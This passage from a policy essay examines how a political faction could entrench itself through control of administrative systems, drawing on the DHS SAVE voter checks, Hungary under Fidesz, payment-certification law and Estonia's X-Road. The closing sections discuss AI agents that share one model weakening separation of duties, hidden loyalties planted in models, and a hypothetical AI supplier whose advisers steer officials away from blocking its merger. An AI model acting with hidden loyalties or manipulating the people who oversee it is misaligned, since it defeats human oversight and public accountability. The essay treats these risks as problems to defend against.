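The citizenship field is the weak point because naturalised citizens do not have to tell the Social Security Administration about their new status until they replace a card or claim a benefit. SAVE can therefore match the right person to a record that is years out of date. DHS acknowledged this problem in internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025, where it warned of "incomplete or false results" and described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. It published the required notice on 31 October, more than five months after the launch.

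Between May 2025 and June 2026, SAVE verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to Sauer. Those flagged were about 0.044% of the voters checked, which does not support claims that noncitizens are registered in huge numbers. In July 2026, the homeland security secretary alleged that 250,000 noncitizens were registered in four states alone. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) notes that it was unclear how DHS had arrived at that figure.

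### How many of the flags are wrong

When a system looks for something rare, many of its findings can be wrong even if its error rate is very low. If, hypothetically, SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 5,000, it would be right about 99.98% of citizens. Among 65 million citizens, it would still produce about 13,000 false flags, or 45% of the 28,635 flags. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, about 23% of the flags would be false.

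The best evidence on the real share is a December 2026 study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, which found that 22% of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens and that the true share was probably higher (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). The study put the share of voters flagged at 0.018%, less than half of what the government's figures imply, perhaps because it covered different states or counted flags differently. If both of its figures are right, SAVE wrongly flagged about one voter in 25,000.

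Some local results were much worse. In Travis County, Texas, a state agency had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 flagged voters, according to the county (The Washington Times, 2026). All three voters flagged in Duval County were citizens, according to the Texas Tribune. Utah reviewed about 2.07 million registrations by combining driver's licence records, federal databases and manual checks. It found one noncitizen, who had never voted, according to Democracy Docket's *Utah reviewed its voter rolls for noncitizens*.

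A supporter of SAVE quoted by The Washington Times was happy with a 98% accuracy rate. That figure cannot mean that SAVE wrongly flags 2% of citizens, because it would then have flagged 1.3 million people. It may describe how many searches reach a clear answer. Even if a system is accurate for nearly everyone, its flag can be a poor reason to remove someone.

DHS tells states not to treat a flag as proof, and says it checks cases manually before reporting them. But flagged voters still have to respond, and those who miss a letter may lose their registration. The burden falls mostly on naturalised citizens. The flags average about 1,100 a state, so even wrongly removing every flagged voter would be unlikely to change a result except in a very close race.

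### The court rulings and the midterm elections

On 22 June 2026, Sooknanan ruled that the new SAVE violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and blocked it nationwide. The government had argued that checking citizenship was a routine use. In Sauer's version, the core purpose of a Social Security number is to identify people, and SAVE uses it for that. Sooknanan defined the purpose more narrowly, as verifying permission to work and eligibility for Social Security benefits. Sauer is right that banks, tax offices and licensing agencies all use the number, but if identifying people counts as its purpose, the routine-use exception would allow nearly any linkage that relies on it.

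The government also has an argument that Congress has already given the new authority that purpose limitation requires, which avoids reading the original purpose broadly. A 1996 law requires immigration authorities to answer states' questions about anyone's citizenship, and bars restrictions on sharing such information "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. Sauer adds that SAVE never labels anyone a noncitizen, that states decide whom to remove, and that the update let SAVE confirm many more citizens than before.

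In July, a Florida court ordered DHS to restore parts of the system for four states that had earlier settled with the department. On 4 September, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend Sooknanan's order, with one judge dissenting. The majority saw little reason to think that the 1996 law implicitly overrode confidentiality rules. On 25 September, the Supreme Court suspended the order while the appeal continues, with three justices dissenting (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). SAVE could therefore run again, but its legality is still undecided.

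Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that blocking SAVE also prevented checks on individual voters, which remain legal during those 90 days, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The dissent objected that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised citizens.

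The decision came too late to affect the November midterms much. News From The States (2026) reports in *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* that five weeks before the vote, the search for noncitizens had not produced purges large enough to matter. Stella writes that the administration also tried to get states to discard thousands of ballots, but mostly failed.

NPR reports that the administration is also using the system to compile lists of adult citizens in each state, which would bring the United States closer to a national population register. By January 2026, the Justice Department had sued 25 states for voter rolls that include Social Security numbers. Many states' rolls also record party registration, so the government could use them to attach a party to millions of federal records. There is no evidence that it has used voter rolls to find its opponents.

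### The Census Bureau's voter study

In August 2026, the Census Bureau published a seven-page report with no named author that matched a commercial voter file to federal records. The check covered 128 million records, and Trump said the report proved that more than 24,000 noncitizens had voted in 2020. The bureau's career staff did not do the work, and the team included people affiliated with a pro-Trump think tank, according to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026).

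A former bureau official, Amy O'Hara, told NPR that mismatched records could have inflated the count. One false match in every 5,300 records would be enough to produce all 24,000 cases. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, points out that the bureau had never before investigated individual voters' eligibility in a specific election. People may answer its surveys less honestly if they think it has started looking for crimes.

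### The case for linking records

Linking records also prevents harm. A pension office that never sees death records will keep paying people who have died, and a benefits office that cannot check earnings has to trust what every applicant reports. About 1,350 agencies use SAVE, and most of their searches are unrelated to voting. According to Sauer, federal agencies had submitted more than 298 million requests, many of them to check eligibility for benefits.

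Voter rolls also need linkage, because election officials often don't hear when voters move or die. A roll full of old entries causes confusion at the polls and suspicion afterwards. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) argues that well-designed maintenance can improve both access and accuracy. Linkage can also reduce paperwork. Denmark has taken its census entirely from linked registers since 1981, so households do not fill in census forms, and it has remained a stable democracy.

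More linkage could prevent some of SAVE's errors. If DHS automatically told the Social Security Administration about every naturalisation, far fewer records would be out of date. In December 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center proposed that Congress add citizenship checks to a different Social Security system, which election offices have used since 2004. Stella reports that the centre thought this system could be more accurate than SAVE and less exposed to political change. Under that plan, Congress would debate and define the new use before officials linked the records, as purpose limitation requires.

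### What language models add

SAVE compares fields and follows fixed rules. Language models could link records that have no fields in common. For example, a caseworker's note might say that a claimant has moved in with a brother who runs the garage by the station. Ordinary matching software cannot use that sentence, but a language model could connect it to a business licence and an address. Language models could also read scanned forms, old handwriting and names spelled differently in another alphabet. Reading 10 million case notes would cost about $4,000 at the price per answer that Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, if each note took no more work than a test question.

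Incompatible formats have kept many records apart even where the law would have allowed agencies to combine them. Language models remove much of that barrier, so people depend more on legal limits to keep their records separate. Those limits may not cover some searches that language models make possible. The Privacy Act covers groups of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number. A language model can search by description instead, for example for anyone whose file mentions a strike. An agency might argue that a collection it searches only in this way falls outside the act.

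A language model can also generate a convincing reason for a false match, which a hurried reviewer may accept. But it could prevent errors by detecting that two people with the same name have different children, or by finding a naturalisation certificate in an old paper file. DHS analysts already search physical records by hand when SAVE cannot confirm someone's citizenship. If DHS used language models only to find suspects, and left voters to find their own certificates, it would produce more flags without correcting more mistakes.

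## When control becomes hard to reverse

A government can abuse payments, audits, benefits or linked records and still be easy to remove. Nixon's White House tried to use the IRS against its opponents in 1972, and Nixon resigned within two years. The claim that control of administrative systems entrenches a government therefore needs more evidence than the claim that it leads to abuse.

### The four premises

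The steps from control to entrenchment amount to an argument with four premises:

1. A faction controls one or more administrative systems.
2. It can use them for its own ends.
3. That use costs its rivals money, organisation or votes.
4. The gain outlasts discovery and correction.

A statute or an organisation chart is weak evidence of control compared with who can dismiss staff and change records. Evidence of misuse comes mainly from comparing how officials treat similar cases. Measuring the harm to rivals requires estimating how they would have done without the misuse, which is rarely possible. The study of Venezuela's petition signers estimated this for individual earnings, but lower earnings among signers do not prove that the opposition parties grew weaker. The last premise, that the gain lasts, takes longest to test, because someone must first expose the abuse and a court, a parliament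 or the voters must try to correct it. The US disputes of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to test this.

### Competitive authoritarianism

Some governments hold real elections for decades while using the state to keep an advantage over their opponents. *Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way 2010) defines these regimes as ones where formal democratic institutions exist and most people see them as the main way to gain power, but where incumbents' abuse of the state gives them a significant advantage. Competition is "real but unfair". Opposition parties can open offices, campaign and sometimes win, whereas under full authoritarianism they have no workable legal route to executive power.

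Every government gets some advantage from holding office. In *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* (2010), Levitsky and Way therefore call the playing field uneven only if incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, systematically favour their own side, and seriously handicap the opposition's ability to organise and compete. Many of the methods they describe are administrative. Mexico's ruling party reportedly drew $1 billion in illicit state finance in the early 1990s, and Peru's government under Alberto Fujimori used the tax agency to protect its friends and punish its enemies. Levitsky and Way also point out that parties without money or media access may collapse between elections, so a government may not need fraud or large-scale repression to stay in power.

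Uneven political competition can give a faction either an advantage or a lock on power. If it has only an advantage, its rivals need more votes or money than they would in a fair contest, but they can still win. A faction has a lock when no result its rivals could realistically achieve would remove it, or when they could take office without gaining control of the state.

Advantages seem to be much more common than locks in countries that began as democracies. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) counts 27 cases of democratic erosion since 1999. In 20 of them the leader left office without establishing authoritarian rule, and in 15 of those 20 cases the successor stopped or reversed the erosion. Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became full autocracies. But the leaders stayed for nine years on average, and some cases were still unresolved. Regimes that were never very democratic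 may last longer. Levitsky and Way followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes from the early 1990s, and more than a dozen such regimes had lasted at least 15 years by 2010. Regimes with close ties to the West democratised. Among the others, those with well-organised, cohesive states and ruling parties were the most stable.

### Hungary under Fidesz

Hungary is the best recent test of the argument because one party controlled its administration for 16 years and then lost an election. That party, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution.

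Fidesz used its majorities to fill the constitutional and supreme courts, the prosecution service, the audit office and the media regulator, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. Many appointees had terms of six, nine or 12 years, longer than the four years between elections. Scheppele (2026) writes in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that the prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025 never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. Fidesz also brought more subjects under "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change.

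Public money went disproportionately to the party's allies. The businessman Lőrinc Mészáros is widely regarded as the main beneficiary of state contracts and investment, according to *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute. The government was also the country's largest advertiser, and Hispán reports that it favoured friendly outlets. bne IntelliNews' *Budapest opposition mayor* describes how state-owned companies funded loyal media, think tanks and civil groups.

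Local governments run by the opposition lost revenue. After the town of Göd elected an opposition council in 2019, the national government put the town's Samsung factory in a special economic zone, so the council lost the factory's business tax, according to 4liberty.eu. Budapest, which elected an opposition mayor the same year, pays a "solidarity contribution" meant to help poorer municipalities. The European Correspondent's *The battle of Budapest* reports that this contribution rose from 5 billion forints in 2018 to 89 billion in 2025. The government set it at 97.74 billion, or about €250 million, for 2026 (Daily News Hungary's *Budapest to pay the price*).

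Fidesz politicians replied that Budapest had earned much less business tax in 2018. Growth in that revenue probably explains part of the rise, but the levy had grown nearly twentyfold. The law scholar Pella (2026) finds that the levy had increasingly become a source of revenue for the central budget. Nearly all large cities also had to pay it, including some that Fidesz ran, so the levy is weaker evidence of punishment than the treatment of Göd.

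Hungary therefore meets the first two premises. There is also good evidence that opposition councils lost money and that opposition parties struggled to reach voters. Nobody knows how many votes the opposition lost as a result, since voters may also have preferred Fidesz for other reasons.

### The election of April 2026

Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, and Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Turnout was a record 79.56%. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that international observers found "no level playing field" but rated voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited. Orbán conceded quickly, and the new government took office 30 days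 after the vote.

Fidesz's electoral advantage did not guarantee it victory, and part of that advantage was open to any party that could win the countryside. Some rural constituencies had only 30,000 voters and some urban ones had 90,000, so a rural vote could count for three times as much (Scheppele, 2026, *How Viktor Orbán Loses*). Village mayors loyal to Fidesz also bought votes and threatened to withhold benefits. Earlier opposition coalitions had rarely campaigned in villages, but Magyar sometimes held six or eight rallies there in a day, and his party, Tisza, went on to win 93 of the 106 constituencies. In 2022 Fidesz had won about 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote (Sadurski, 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*), and four years later Tisza won 71% of the seats with nearly the same share of the vote.

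Fidesz also left its opponents room to operate. Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) reports that the party relied on legal changes and administrative pressure without using overt repression. When Hungarian prosecutors pursued Magyar over a minor offence, the European Parliament refused to lift the immunity he held as a member. This fits Levitsky and Way's finding about ties to the West, and it makes Hungary a poor guide to countries that no outside body can restrain.

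### What the new government could reverse

Winning the election would not have been enough to undo Fidesz's appointments. One of the traps Fidesz left, according to Scheppele, was that parliament needed the consent of a three-member Fiscal Council to pass a budget. If it had no budget by 31 March, the president could dissolve it and call an election. Fidesz had chosen the president and all three council members, whose terms ran until 2029, 2031 and 2034. A government with an ordinary majority would have risked dissolution every spring.

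Tisza was able to undo these constraints because it had more than the 133 seats needed to amend the constitution. In July 2026 it removed the president, abolished the council's veto and moved public finance out of the cardinal laws, according to OSW. It also brought back an age limit and shorter terms for constitutional judges, which removed four of the 15 from the court. The government set up an office to recover public assets, began reviewing old contracts, and said it would stop advertising in the main pro-Fidesz media group. Earlier that summer, Scheppele had expected the president and the constitutional court to stall the most important reforms, but they did not manage to.

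With nine fewer seats, however, Tisza could have governed but not changed the constitution. A strictly proportional system would have given it about 106 seats, so it owed its supermajority to the electoral system that Fidesz had designed. In Poland, a coalition that narrowly won in 2023 had made only modest progress after three years because a hostile president and constitutional tribunal could block its laws. An opponent who beat Fidesz by a normal margin would have found its appointments nearly impossible to undo.

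Tisza's methods were also controversial. The party limited prime ministers to eight years in office and members of parliament to 12, counting past terms, which bars Orbán from returning as prime minister and many Fidesz members from standing again. In *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, McCarthy (2026) argues that Magyar's mandate does not extend to weakening constitutional and judicial barriers. OSW reports a wider concern that a future supermajority could interfere with state institutions just as extensively. If each new government has to rewrite the constitution to govern, the next one may find it easier to entrench itself.

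Hungary may also slip back. Scheppele cites research that found that 90% of the democracies that recovered from a period of decline in the last 30 years declined again within five years. Corrales and Stokes's more hopeful figures are compatible with this finding because they cover how leaders left office, not whether the recovery lasted.

### Centralised data, expired emergencies and indispensable contractors

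Some changes concentrate control without anyone misusing it. Suppose an elected government merges tax, benefit and health records to reduce fraud, and everyone who uses them follows the law. Only the first premise is then true, and it may not stay true, because a government normally loses the advantages of office when it leaves, and the next one will inherit the same records.

But a later government, or the same one under pressure, may find a new use for the data. Hungarian officials reportedly used databases built for public health messages to send political ones, according to Hispán. ODIHR found that the government also used data from people who had registered for its programmes to send them messages that largely echoed Fidesz's campaign. The intentions of whoever merges the records therefore matter less than whether officials would need someone else's permission to use those records differently.

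Emergency powers can help a government entrench itself even if they end on the promised day. In six months, a government could use them to appoint regulators for nine years, sign ten-year contracts or copy an agency's records, all of which would outlast the emergency. In Hungary, Fidesz kept renewing its emergency powers from 2020. The new government wrote its first bill to end them, and the bill took 60 pages because simply cancelling Orbán's decrees would have left people unsure what the law was. An expiry date is therefore a weak safeguard unless parliament also reviews what the government did with the powers.

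Dependence on a contractor may be the hardest of these situations to reverse because, unlike removing a judge, ending it takes more than a two-thirds majority. The government also needs staff who know how the system works. Suppose a company has run a country's pension payments for 15 years, and the ministry's own programmers have retired. A new government could lawfully end the contract immediately, but pensions must still be paid every month. If a replacement would take three years to build, the company can demand better terms throughout that time. It could also help the faction that hired it by delaying changes that the new government orders or by letting old allies see the data.

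Fidesz handed 21 universities and other bodies to private foundations, which were exempt from public audits and freedom-of-information requests. It also hurriedly privatised the defence sector before the 2026 election. The new government plans to take the universities back, which should be easier than replacing a payment contractor because university staff can carry on teaching.

AI could make a supplier more powerful by giving it influence over decisions as well as operations. 80,000 Hours imagines a company, Apex AI, that provides a government council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking the company's merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is dropped. The problem is realistic because officials who depend on a supplier for analysis will struggle to judge the supplier's advice about itself.

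Suppliers do not always stay loyal to the faction that hired them, though. After Fidesz lost, one of Orbán's business allies offered to give the new government a large media group. Forethought recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help only if a second provider could take over, so the state would also need up-to-date copies of the software and data and some staff who had practised running the system. AI that can read old code may help a government take a system back from a contractor, but the government could then come to depend on the AI's supplier.

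### Force, local government and the cost of misuse

A government that loses an election and refuses to leave cannot stay in office through administrative control alone, because it also needs police or soldiers who will obey it. Orbán had an elite security force whose leader had once been his bodyguard, but he conceded, so its loyalty was never tested. Hungary is therefore evidence about whether administrative control can prevent an election defeat, but not about what happens if the loser resists.

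Armed force also depends on administration because soldiers need pay and supplies, as Kapp found in 1920. But the Bolsheviks held Petrograd for three weeks before they got any cash from the State Bank. The objection is right that a faction with enough armed support can seize a payment system, and that controlling the payment system alone is not enough to seize an army.

Another objection is that no single faction controls every system, because regional and local governments run their own. This is a real protection in a federation such as the United States, where states raise their own taxes, run elections and keep the voter rolls. The protection is weaker where local governments depend on the central government for money or permission to tax. The Council of Europe (2021) urged Hungary to reverse its centralisation and let local authorities set their own taxes. Even so, Budapest kept its opposition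 mayor throughout the dispute over the levy. Soon after the election, and apparently before Orbán left office, the State Treasury suspended the city's payments for about 60 days because the next instalment would have endangered wages and services (Daily News Hungary's *Budapest receives huge financial relief from controversial levy*). National databases can also make local systems less independent, as when states rely on SAVE to check their voter rolls.

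The strongest objection is that misuse damages the state the faction relies on. The European Union withheld billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and attacks on judicial independence. By the end of April 2026, the central government had run up 91% of the deficit planned for the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ditching corruption paid off* (2026). Hospital air-conditioning systems were 15 years old on average, and some were more than 40. Hispán lists economic stagnation, high inflation and worsening public services among the reasons voters turned against Fidesz. If so, the way Fidesz governed helped end its advantage, although inflation and slow growth also have other causes.

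### Whether AI would lower that cost

A faction that replaces skilled officials with loyal ones usually gets worse administration. AI agents that could do officials' work might remove this trade-off, because a faction could then have a tax office that was both competent and obedient. The faction could also punish opponents more precisely. It could find a few organisations that criticise it and delay only their grants, rather than cutting funding to a whole city. Everyone else would still receive good service and have little reason to complain.

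This would have solved only part of Fidesz's problem. AI agents could have processed claims faster, but they would not have recovered money lost to inflated contracts or persuaded the European Union to release its funds. If AI made public services so good that most voters were content, the government might also win fairly, which would not be entrenchment.

More advanced AI could have a larger effect. 80,000 Hours points out that governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and productive, because workers pay taxes. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, a government would lose less revenue by neglecting its citizens. This forecast assumes an economy that does not yet exist, and voters could still punish the neglect if elections remained free.

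### Comparison with military and media control

Media control and administrative control work more slowly than a military coup. Media control limits what voters hear about the government and its rivals. Administrative control is the easiest of the three to disguise as routine government work.

Fidesz combined administrative and media control. According to Scheppele, its allies had taken over about 80% of media outlets, and state advertising helped to pay for them. These outlets were unlikely to report on misused contracts. Because Fidesz used both kinds of control together, it is difficult to say how much either achieved alone, but they did not keep Fidesz in power once voters were angry enough and had a credible alternative. Magyar bypassed these outlets and reached people through social media and village rallies.

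Forethought's paper treats military force as the main route to an AI-enabled coup, and loyal AI in government mostly as support, through surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents. The evidence so far fits that ranking. Administrative control can probably prolong a government's hold on power by years and make a successor's work much harder. To make that hold hard to reverse, the government would probably also need force or control over who may vote and how officials count the votes. Venezuela's government used force as well, jailing opponents and relying on the army.

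Voters' beliefs also affect whether an advantage becomes hard to reverse. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) warn that people who think their country has passed a point of no return may stop doing what is needed to defeat an autocrat in an election. Corrales and Stokes found that turnout surged in the six cases where leaders lost re-election.

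## Separation of duties and limits on access

Fidesz filled the bodies that could have checked it with its own appointees, and undoing this took a constitutional majority. Stopping a faction before it controls a system is usually easier than removing it afterwards. The main way to prevent such a takeover is to divide control so that nobody has enough authority and access to misuse the system alone. This works only if those who share control, whether people or AI agents, are independent of one another.

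### Three ways to limit what one person can do

US federal agencies choose their security controls from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue published by the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One control, separation of duties, divides a task among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. Another, least privilege, gives users, and the software acting for them, only the access that their work requires. A third, dual authorisation or two-person control, blocks a particular command until two authorised people approve it.

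In a pension office, separation of duties means that the clerk who enters a pensioner's new bank account cannot also approve payments to it. Least privilege means that the clerk can open files from only one district. Dual authorisation means that two senior officials must approve any command to cancel 10,000 pensions at once. An office can have one of these controls without the others. If it divides the work carefully but lets every clerk read every file, any clerk could find out where an opposition politician's mother lives.

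The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains that separating duties forces a wrongdoer to collude with at least one other person, and that a second person often catches mistakes. NIST adds that the staff who manage access should not also manage the audit logs, since they could otherwise give themselves access and erase the evidence. It suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to make collusion harder, and tells agencies to review regularly whether users still need their access. The Treasury broke the rule of least privilege in 2025 when it mistakenly gave Marko Elez write access, although his approved work needed only read access.

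Separation of duties and limits on access work better against dishonest employees than against an agency's leaders. NIST leaves each agency to decide which commands need dual authorisation, meaning approval by two people, and who may give that approval. An agency head who found this requirement inconvenient could apply it to fewer commands.

### Personal liability for payments

US law separates certifying payments from disbursing them, and makes the officials who do each personally responsible. The U.S. Code's *Payments* (2011) generally allows only officials chosen by the Treasury to send out an agency's money. The U.S. Code's *Vouchers* allows them to pay only on a certified voucher, a formal request for payment. The certifying official is responsible for the facts on the voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability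 of certifying officials*, that official must repay the government if the law prohibited the payment or the certificate was misleading.

This liability is strict, meaning it applies even to an official who was not negligent. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explains the rule in *Authority to Recover Travel Payments Made in Violation of Federal Regulations* (2020). The disbursing official only has to check that the voucher is in proper form, certified and correctly calculated.

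Suppose an agency head orders a certifying officer to approve $2 million for an ally's charity, and no law permits the grant. If the officer approves it, he or she could personally owe the government that amount. This gives the officer a selfish reason to refuse in addition to the moral one, and the officer can cite it without sounding disloyal.

Congress meant someone outside the executive branch to decide when to forgive such debts. The statute lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, relieve an officer who relied on official records and could not reasonably have found the error. The Comptroller General may also relieve an officer if no law specifically prohibited the payment and the government took on the obligation in good faith and got value for its money. In 1975 the Comptroller General held that officers who doubted a payment's legality could fully protect themselves only by requesting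 and following a decision from that office. An agency's own lawyers could not bind its certifying officers.

The Justice Department rejected this arrangement in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Comptroller General's Authority to Relieve Disbursing and Certifying Officials From Liability* (1991). The department relied on a 1986 Supreme Court ruling that the Comptroller General may not exercise executive powers, because Congress can remove that official. It also argued that the president must be free to supervise officials and decide whom to sue. Under its new policy, the department would not sue an official whose agency's general counsel had advised that the payment was legal. Officers who want relief must now ask their own agency, according to the Treasury Department's training sheet *Job Aid 2*.

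The change weakened the officer's reason to refuse. A faction that controls an agency's general counsel can supply the legal opinion, and the officer then has little to fear from a lawsuit. The government may also be unable to recover the money if it does not settle the officer's accounts within three years. That is shorter than a presidential term, so a new administration may be too late to recover payments made in its predecessor's first year.

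Liability can also fall on someone with little power to resist. The 2020 opinion followed an audit of travel by Tom Price, a former health secretary. The auditors concluded that $392,787 of spending, mostly on charter flights, had broken federal rules. The Office of Legal Counsel took no position on their findings. It explained that an official who benefits from an improper payment to someone else is generally not liable for it, but the official who certified the payment may be, a result it conceded was "not intuitive". One officer's refusal may not stop a payment, because an agency head can certify the voucher personally or authorise someone else to do it.

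Personal liability gives officers no similar reason to resist an order to withhold money, because they may have to repay an unlawful payment but owe nothing if they hold back a lawful one. An officer who hears that an opposition charity's grant is "under review" even has a financial reason to wait, since they could be liable if the payment proved unlawful. This liability therefore makes it harder for a faction to direct money unlawfully to its allies but does little to stop it from cutting off its opponents' funding.

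### Why approvers need to be independent

Suppose a payment needs three approvals, and a faction has a 10% chance of corrupting each approver through bribes, threats or persuasion. If those chances are independent, the faction's chance of corrupting all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if one agency head can replace all three approvers, and the faction has a 10% chance of corrupting the agency head, its chance of getting the payment approved rises to about one in ten, roughly 100 times higher. It would still be about one in ten if the agency head controlled ten approvers. Fidesz had chosen all three members of Hungary's Fiscal Council, so they were little more of a check on Fidesz than one member would have been.

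If the faction instead wants to stop a payment, it needs only one of the three approvers, and the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A rule that every payment needs three approvals therefore makes it easier to cut off someone's payments. To prevent that, an agency would need to require several approvals to stop a payment that is already due.

AI agents could undermine independence without anyone replacing an official. An agency might use one agent to enter payments, another to check that they are lawful and a third to send them, each with its own account and permissions. These duties are formally separate, but if all three agents run on the same model, they share its weaknesses. A forged invoice that gets past one will probably get past the others, and anyone who can secretly alter the model controls all three. If the model has a 10% chance of carrying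 out a particular unlawful order, the chance that all three agents carry it out is close to 10%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if their decisions were independent.

NIST is working on guidance for applying its controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated in October 2026, lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects, but the outline on the page covers only predictive AI. (A September 2026 executive order tells agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence.") Until NIST publishes the guidance on agents, an agency could probably divide duties among three copies of one model and claim to have separated them.

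### How to restore independence

The most direct remedy is for different authorities to appoint the approvers. Suppose a faction has a 10% chance of corrupting any one authority, independent of the others. Its chance of controlling all three approvers is 10% if one authority appoints them all, but 1% if a second authority appoints one of them. The split between paying agencies and the Treasury protects against a rogue agency head, but much less against a president, who can replace the leaders of both. The 1991 opinion also makes it hard for Congress to give an approval step to its own auditor. Other countries face fewer limits on doing this. Portugal has long required its Court of Auditors to approve many large public contracts in advance.

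AI agents that check one another should run on different models from different suppliers. NIST has a similar standard for filters that inspect files passing between secure networks. Under that standard, two filters are independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries, such as image software from different vendors. Agents built on the same model would not be independent by that standard.

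Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the same idea in Forethought's paper when they propose buying critical AI systems from several suppliers. One supplier's models could then monitor another's, so a hidden loyalty in one would be less dangerous. They warn that several contractors may not provide several independent systems. If three firms sell a ministry claims software but all license the same underlying model, the ministry still has a single point of failure. They also want AI companies to divide a model's development among several teams, so that no one team could insert a hidden loyalty unnoticed.

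Using several suppliers has drawbacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, and that centralised AI development might improve security and reduce racing between developers. A benefits agency using two suppliers would also have to connect and test two systems, and the second company might gain access to sensitive records. If the two models disagreed on 2% of a million claims, people would have to settle 20,000 claims.

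Using models from different companies may also help less than it seems to, because they often learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. If two models each have a 10% chance of approving a particular unlawful order, and their errors are independent, both will approve it 1% of the time. If the second model approves it in half the cases where the first does, both will approve it 5% of the time. Forethought's paper adds that suppliers can monitor each other's systems only if no single developer is far ahead.

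Human approval is most useful for a short list of actions that could do great harm. These might include stopping payments to many people at once, copying a whole register, granting write access, and changing the instructions that AI agents follow. Approvers need to see an action's total effect, because a change that looks harmless in one file may remove thousands of people from a programme. The system should also add up related actions over time, because otherwise a faction could avoid a limit of 1,000 cancellations by making 900 every day.

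A faction that already controls the government could try to abolish these rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. They also think that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy chance. On that view, a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined leader could eventually remove it.

### Estonia's X-Road

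Estonia shows that agencies can share information without putting it all in one place. Since 2001 they have exchanged data through X-Road, a common set of software and rules. Each agency keeps its own database and answers specific questions from others. If a benefits office needs to confirm where a child lives, the exchange works like this:

1. The office's X-Road server signs and encrypts a request and sends it directly to the population register's server.
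2. The register's server checks whether the register has allowed that office to use this service.
3. If so, it returns the address, and not the rest of the child's record.
4. Both servers keep a signed and time-stamped record of the exchange.

A central authority decides who may join the network, but agencies' answers to each other's requests do not pass through a central database. A thief or dishonest employee who gets into one agency's records therefore does not get everyone's tax, health and police records. An agency that wants a new kind of information has to persuade the agency that holds it to offer a new service. Officials there can refuse, or later cut off a service that others have misused. The health agency that sent ICE a copy of its Medicaid data did not have these options.

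X-Road does not control who may use information within the agency that requested it. The population register can recognise a request from the police, but the police are mainly responsible for deciding which officers may send one. X-Road also does not stop an agency from misusing its own records. A tax office could audit the government's opponents without requesting data from another agency.

A government that controlled every agency could order each of them to open its services, then request data on every person in turn. Estonia has about 1.3 million people, so requesting each person's records from ten registers would take about 13 million requests, or about 36 hours at 100 requests a second. Most registers use the same personal code for each Estonian, so the records would be easy to combine. In 2021 a hacker exploited a flaw in a government service to download nearly 300,000 identity photos,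 so large-scale copying through individual requests is a practical risk.

The logs would record such a search, and Estonians can look up some of the queries made about them. But a faction in charge of every agency would care about this record only if someone outside its control could read the logs and act on them. X-Road makes it harder for one agency to take over the others' data, but it cannot make the agencies politically independent.

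### Emergency access

Limits on access are hardest to apply in emergencies, because any rule that delays access can also delay help. Suppose a payment system fails two days before pensions are due, and the only engineer who can repair it lacks write access. Waiting a week for two committees to approve access would make the pensions late and harm the people the rule is meant to protect.

NIST allows agencies to create emergency accounts that bypass the normal approval process. It says software should disable these accounts after a set period, rather than leaving an administrator to do so when convenient. Agencies may also let staff override access limits when lives or critical work are at risk, provided the system records each override. NIST advises agencies to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety requires an immediate response. It leaves each agency to decide who may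 declare an emergency and how long access should last.

A faction could exploit this discretion by declaring an emergency whenever it wanted access. The health officials who handed over Medicaid records in 2025 were also under pressure to act quickly. Someone other than the person who wants access should therefore declare the emergency. In the pension failure, two on-call officials from different organisations could approve the engineer's access within minutes. Access might last 24 hours, and any extension could require approval from someone more senior outside the agency.

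The system should also automatically notify an outside body, such as an inspector general or the legislature's auditor, as soon as the access begins. If the engineer had to inform the auditor afterwards, a faction could skip that step. The notice could go to a few cleared officials without becoming public if a faction wanted it kept secret for security reasons.

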